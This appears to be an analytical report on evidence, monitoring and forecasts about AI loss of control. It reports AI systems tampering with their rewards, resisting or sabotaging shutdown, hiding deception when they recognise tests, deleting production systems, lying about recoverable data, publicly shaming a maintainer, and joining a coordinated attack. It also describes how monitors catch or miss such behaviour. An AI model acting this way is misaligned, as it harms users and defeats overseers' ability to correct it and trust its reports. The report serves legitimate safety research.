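Uuk and colleagues examined how good the published evidence is that AI systems have any of eight properties, mostly capabilities, that writers on the subject consider relevant to loss of control. They assessed 19 studies that they had found by August 2025. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

Each assessment covered three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, a test of whether a model can recognize test questions may instead measure whether it memorized them in training. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important aspects of the property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

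Three of the researchers independently rated each kind of validity as reasonable, as grounds for caution or as insufficient, and the majority decided. They then applied a fixed rule:

- If any of the three ratings was "insufficient", the evidence was "speculative", whichever way it pointed.
- If at least two were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", the study made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its result.
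- In all other cases, the study made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

The overall verdict on a property was the strongest one from any study, provided no other study contradicted it. If studies disagreed, the better-supported side received a weak verdict, and an even split counted as speculative.

| Property | What the system does | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
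| Agency | Plans and pursues goals on its own | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creates and maintains copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a goal that fitted its training but not its later use | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its developers score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
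| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

In an experiment on reward hacking, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. The result shows that models can go from cheating on tasks to tampering with their reward, but it is weak evidence about whether they would do so after ordinary training.

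In research on self-preservation, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in invented crises in which someone was about to shut them down. The models could keep pursuing their goal only by doing something harmful, so they may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to preserve themselves. The two studies of replication disagreed, and neither tested the whole sequence of obtaining computers, avoiding detection and keeping copies running.

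Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability, so a likely disaster and a remote one could both receive it. The researchers did not combine the eight verdicts into an estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would work together.

The rule makes a weak verdict hard to avoid. No assessment was rated "reasonable" for external validity, so a study could reach a "highly" verdict only if it was rated "reasonable" for both other kinds of validity. Only the study of situational awareness by Phuong and colleagues (2025) met this condition, and it found evidence against models having the property. Most experiments examine one narrow behaviour, so they can hardly cover every aspect of deception or persuasion. Several narrow experiments might do so together, but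 the rule does not combine their results. Deception, with seven assessments, therefore has the same verdict as goal misgeneralisation, with one.

The ratings also involved a good deal of judgement. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and 79% of their individual ratings were "caution". Uuk and colleagues estimate that more generous raters might have found agency and strategic deception highly plausible, while stricter ones would have called six of the eight properties speculative.

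The review covers studies of systems from mid-2025 or earlier. Its conclusion about situational awareness is probably the most out of date, since OpenAI's agents reasoned at length in July 2026 about who would check their work and how. The review also leaves out passive loss of control. These limits could make it understate the risk, but the researchers also favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report alarming results.

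Low external validity is the hardest limit to overcome. A realistic test of replication would have to let a system try to copy itself to computers outside the laboratory, which no responsible researcher would allow. Uuk and colleagues accept that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, so the evidence for these properties might remain weak even if systems had them.

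The accidents of 2026 provide some of the missing realism, because they were unscripted and affected real computers, but they are poor experiments. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that in every case some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time and the models had a route to the internet. Without the full prompts, outsiders also cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from badly written instructions.

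### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which models complied during explicit tests but changed strategy once monitoring seemed to have relaxed. Safety training can make the problem worse. Researchers who had deliberately trained models to deceive found that safety training sometimes taught the models to recognise tests and hide their deception better.

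A simple model shows the effect on test results. Suppose that a system misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, except that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does in a share *a* of tests. The testers then measure

measured rate = (1 − a) · p

If *p* is 1% and the system recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.01%. The new version looks ten times safer, but it behaves the same in ordinary use.

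Testers could correct for this if they knew *a*, but *a* is also hard to measure. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. Uuk and colleagues rated that study's construct validity as insufficient, partly because the models may have seen the test questions during training. Asking a model whether it is being tested also shows only how it answers that question.

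Believing that it is in a test can also make a model less careful. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise when it uploaded a malicious software package in one of Anthropic's tests. It had noted in its written reasoning that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and was "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model always behaves its best when it suspects a test, and the true rate of misbehaviour may be higher or lower than the measured rate.

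### Seven signs to watch for

Because tests have these limits, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of systems in use. They borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to detect preparations for an attack. They propose seven indicators, which are types of behaviour that would be worrying if they occurred. An indication is documented evidence that such behaviour has occurred, in a laboratory or in ordinary use.

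| Indicator | Examples of what a monitor might find |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Different treatment of users who are easier to influence |
| Deception | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Concealed errors, resistance to shutdown |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, requests for permissions or transfers of data |
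| Goal misgeneralisation | Success by harmful methods, failure in unfamiliar settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Changes nobody logged, a gradual decline in truthfulness |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the easiest indicator to monitor, because a log can show a connection that nobody approved, whatever the system was trying to do. It was also the only one that the Institute for Security and Technology found in all the incidents it examined in August 2026.

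Identifying scheming or deception requires interpreting the system's behaviour. After the Replit agent deleted the database in 2025, it created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deleted data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat the case as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming. The agent's claim was false, but researchers can only infer that it wanted to avoid correction. Uuk and colleagues cite a warning from Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who compare research on AI scheming to the work of 1970s researchers who claimed to have taught apes language. In both fields, researchers risk attributing human-like reasoning to behaviour that may have a simpler explanation.

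Counting indicators can also exaggerate the evidence when one act appears under three headings. The institute seems to have avoided this in August. Its criteria list three indicators as a sign of level 4, but it placed the incidents in the UK AI Security Institute's case at level 2, even though it found three indicators there.

The risk in ordinary use is hard to estimate from laboratory results. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, but this rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Stating more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

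### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience looks for signs of misaligned or covert AI behaviour in what users post online. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method used by its Loss of Control Observatory. The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI together with either suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that a post gave clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that an ordinary error was a less likely explanation.

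| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and experiments | 698 |

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected an AI agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and the agent wrote and published a blog post to shame him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not call for anything like this. Most incidents were much milder, with 96% scoring 5 or 6. Few, if any, of the incidents would count as loss of control under a definition that requires there to be no clear way to regain control.

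Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject cannot easily explain the trend. But neither figure measures how much people were using AI agents. If usage also grew fivefold, each agent may have been no more likely to misbehave than before.

More recent counts are higher. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice the June figure. The attack on Hugging Face became public that month, which may have made people more likely to notice and post about such behaviour. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 so far, most of them from software developers. The true number is probably higher, because the observatory counts only incidents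 that somebody notices, considers important and posts about on X.

False reports, by contrast, inflate the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that users can fake screenshots, exaggerate, or mistake an ordinary error for scheming, and that some posts may describe experiments. They instructed the scoring model to choose the lower score when in doubt. To check the model, they had two experts score 52 posts and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between the model and their combined judgement. The model was therefore about as consistent as a human reader, but neither could tell whether a convincing screenshot was genuine.

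### Traces that outsiders can see

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) identifies 12 kinds of trace, including social media posts. It draws on existing research and 14 interviews with specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information). It rates each kind of trace by how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. Five received the highest rating for how much they would reveal.

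| Trace | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run the most capable models | Medium |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies of a system | Low, but high with a regulator's access |

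The other seven include purchasing records, public code repositories and incident databases. Bollinger and colleagues recommend starting with three approaches. The first is transcripts, which they favour because the observatory has already shown that the method works on a large scale. The second is to look for unexpected connections and copies, particularly through traffic to the few cloud companies that host the most capable models. An agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning. The third is to compare what a system tells its operators with what it does, because the interviewees considered a system's output the most reliable behavioural sign.

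The first recommendation is not fully independent, because Shaffer Shane advised the researchers throughout the project. The second conflicts with their claim that none of the three approaches needs the cooperation of AI developers or security agencies. Cloud companies can see the traffic, but outsiders mostly cannot, and in their own table the researchers rate the search for unexpected connections as hardly feasible without a regulator's powers. Traffic to a model provider would probably not have revealed the July 2026 attack anyway, because OpenAI was running its own models.

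Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information is not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, but it can reveal trends and give regulators a reason to request private records. They also warn that more systems may move from the cloud to private computers, where outsiders can see less.

They consider the most urgent danger to be an agent that exceeds its intended role after an organisation has deliberately installed it. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix. It selected deleting and rebuilding the live environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Testing the model alone would not have shown what it could do with that much access.

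The interviews also suggest that people check an agent less carefully once it has proved useful. A monitor should therefore record what people do as well as what the agent does. If the warehouse manager used to spend two minutes checking each large order and now approves each one within three seconds, the firm has an early sign of passive loss of control, even if every order is correct.

### Why most alarms would be false

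Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor flags 99% of bad runs and 1% of good ones. In a million runs, the results would be:

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

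99 / 10,098 ≈ 1%

Catching the one remaining bad run would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, but reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about half. A second monitor with the same accuracy could achieve nearly the same result by rechecking every flagged run, if its errors were independent of the first monitor's.

The observatory faces this problem on a large scale. If its scoring model wrongly accepted only 0.3% of the 183,420 posts, about 550 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be mistakes, and a check of 52 posts could not reveal so small an error rate. But such mistakes would probably have grown in line with the number of filtered posts, which rose only 1.7 times, so the upward trend is more reliable than the total. Investigators could test the total by contacting the people who wrote a random sample of the posts.

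Whether a monitor with so many false alarms is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. Applied to Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the monitor in the example would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs along with the six bad ones. One person spending ten minutes on each flagged run could review them all in six weeks, but would need nearly twelve years to read every run. If each alarm automatically stopped the agent, though, more than 200 harmless runs would end early for every bad one. That might be acceptable in a test, where someone can restart the run, but not in a hospital whose staff depend on the agent.

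## Forecasts and probabilities

Tests and monitors provide evidence about particular systems. A government deciding how much to spend on precautions also has to judge how likely AI is to cause serious harm over the next few decades, and nobody can calculate that likelihood from test results. Researchers therefore collect estimates from people who study AI and from people who have predicted other events accurately.

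### The expert panel's forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

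The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event occurred, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it would happen by 2035.

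Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough probability for 2035:

0.62 × 0.5 = 31%

The same calculation gives 35% for superforecasters. For 2031, the figures are about 16% and 18%. These are not necessarily what the median forecaster believes, because someone with a typical answer to one question may have an unusual answer to the other. Three invented experts show the problem:

| | Event by 2050 | If it happens, by 2035 | Event by 2035 |
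|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Second expert | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Third expert | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 60% | 50% | 18% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 30%, which is higher than the 18% median of the experts' own estimates for 2035. With other answers, the product can be too low. It would also be too low if the forecasters' timing estimates included events after 2050.

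The panel's financial threshold is high compared with its threshold for deaths. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds he took partly from laws on frontier AI. The panel's financial threshold is a hundred times Casper's. Under the panel's thresholds, a cyberattack that cost $90 billion would not count unless it also killed 50 people, while an air crash that killed 60 could.

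Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Many such events would involve no loss of control. If criminals instruct a model to shut down a hospital network and it does so, they still control the model, and engineers might correct an error in a power grid within an hour. The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control by some definitions, but it did far too little damage to count toward the forecast. The 62% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of losing control of AI.

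### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The forecasters considered a future of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' estimates with no assumption about the pace of progress.

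| Median expert's assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high if AI progress is rapid. These forecasts are conditional, not causal, so they do not imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. For example, progress might be rapid because governments were racing each other, and their rivalry could itself make a catastrophe more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this problem.

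Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed on whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Other surveys give very different figures. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. They put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but they counted $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic.

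Definitions explain only part of the variation in forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on forecasts. Both the concerned group and the sceptical group estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

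### Forecasts since July

The panel's tenth survey was about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, it closed on 7 July, the day before OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

In September the institute launched a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four AI models. On 10 September the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All three medians are higher than the experts' estimates from before the attack. The attack may have contributed to the difference, but the comparison cannot establish that, because the forecasters were different too.

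AI models have become good at forecasting ordinary events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. But the answers to the competition's questions were known within months. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Models also learn from what people write, so if they agreed with human experts, that would not independently confirm the experts' forecasts.

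### Forecasting platforms

Members of the public can also publish forecasts on Metaculus or bet play money on Manifold. The table combines two Metaculus questions, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* and a more severe version of it, with two Manifold questions, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* and *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*. All four forecasts date from before July 2026.

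| Platform | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 75% (January 2025) |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 25% (December 2024) |
| Manifold | AI incident with $1 billion in damage, counting each death as $10 million | End of 2030 | 71% (October 2025) |
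| Manifold | Loss of control with over $100 million in damage | End of 2026 | 25% (May 2026) |

The first estimate is far above the roughly 16% that the expert panel's medians imply for 2031. The panel's threshold for deaths is lower than Metaculus's, so if both groups mainly expected deadly accidents, the panel's figure should be higher. Metaculus users may instead expect losses of between $1 billion and $100 billion, or they may be more pessimistic.

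The Metaculus questions come closer to loss of control than the panel's question does. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that the AI system must behave unexpectedly, and that disasters people ordered or caused by negligence do not count. Negligence includes failing to monitor the system, so this rule excludes a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted even if it had cost $1 billion, because OpenAI's staff had let the agents continue after an alarm.

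### What a clean record proves

Experience might seem a better guide than opinion, but a record without failures proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose that every use of a system has the same probability *p* of failing, and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

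The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses.

For society-wide catastrophes, each trial is more like a year than a run. The approximation fails with so few trials, but the exact equation still works. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 53%, and fifty years rule out an annual risk above about 6%.

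Both assumptions behind the formula fail for AI. Runs are not independent if they share a weakness. If a developer tests ten tasks 100 times each, and whether the system fails depends entirely on the task, the 1,000 runs amount to ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 26%. Failures in use can also happen together. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because they were exchanging messages, whereas 700 independent failures would have been spread over many different tests.

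Test results may also not hold in use, because developers replace their models every few months, users grant the models new permissions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Even a small gap in the tests can matter more than the number of runs. If 1,000 clean runs represent 99% of a system's uses, and the system fails every time in the remaining 1%, a million uses could produce 13,000 failures rather than 3,000.

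### Heavy-tailed losses

Counting failures also ignores their size. Losses are heavy-tailed when much of the total comes from rare, very large events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of AI incidents cost $1 million, 9% cost $10 million, 0.9% cost $100 million and 0.1% cost $1 billion. The average cost is $3.7 million. But a record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none that cost more than $10 million, and the average in such a record would be about $1.8 million.

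If the same pattern continued up to $10 trillion, with each tenfold increase in cost making an incident a tenth as common, the true average cost would be $7.3 million. But only one incident in 10,000 would cost more than $1 billion, so there is a 99% chance that a record of 100 incidents would contain none of them and would look no different. An insurer that based its prices on past claims might make a profit for many years and then lose everything in a single incident.

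The panel's forecasts imply an even heavier tail. The number of deaths rises from 50 at the lower threshold to about 800 million at the higher one, a factor of 16 million, while the median expert's probability for 2050 falls only from 62% to 2%, a factor of 31. The comparison is rough, because an event can also reach the lower threshold through financial damage alone. But it suggests that the experts do not see the worst catastrophes as larger versions of ordinary accidents. If they are right, counting ordinary accidents would be little help in estimating how likely those catastrophes are.

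### The forecasters' record on AI

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On four questions about AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

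The Forecasting Research Institute found the same problem in its expert panel. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating the progress". A reader objected that there were only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five were a smaller advance than they seemed.

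*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a study in which forecasters expected certain dangerous abilities to appear no earlier than 2030, although AI models already had some of them. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, but overestimated how prominent AI would become with the public.

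Experts who underestimate what AI can do may not underestimate the harm, because harm also depends on how well people defend themselves. But a reader who thinks the panel's experts are still too cautious about progress can use their estimates for a future with rapid progress, in which the estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is 5% instead of 2%.

### The objection of false precision

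Estimates of the worst outcomes may not deserve to be treated as probabilities. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people trust published probabilities because most come from a tested method, whereas estimates of existential risk may be only guesses. It also argues that governments must justify their policies to the public, and "an expert thinks it is 10%" is not a justification. The essay does not object to forecasting in general, and one of its two writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

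Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that the usual way to hold forecasters accountable is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't help much with a prediction that everyone will die. As a partial answer, he suggests that people can observe smaller losses, which may be evidence about larger risks. For instance, the panel expects the FBI to record $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the true figure will soon be known. But in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, which gives little support to the idea that such checks show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

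A better reply is that a government cannot avoid making a judgement by refusing to give a number. If it spends nothing on precautions, it is acting as if the risk were negligible. It often needs only to know whether the risk is above some level, not exactly what it is. Suppose that a safeguard costs $5 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It is worth the money if that chance is above

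5 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.1%

Someone who put the chance at 0.12%, like the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, could support this safeguard, and so could someone who put it at 20%. If the safeguard cost $500 billion, the chance would have to be above 10% to justify it, and the two would disagree. The objection is strongest against such expensive measures, because the people who have to pay for them can reasonably ask how the forecasters arrived at their figure.
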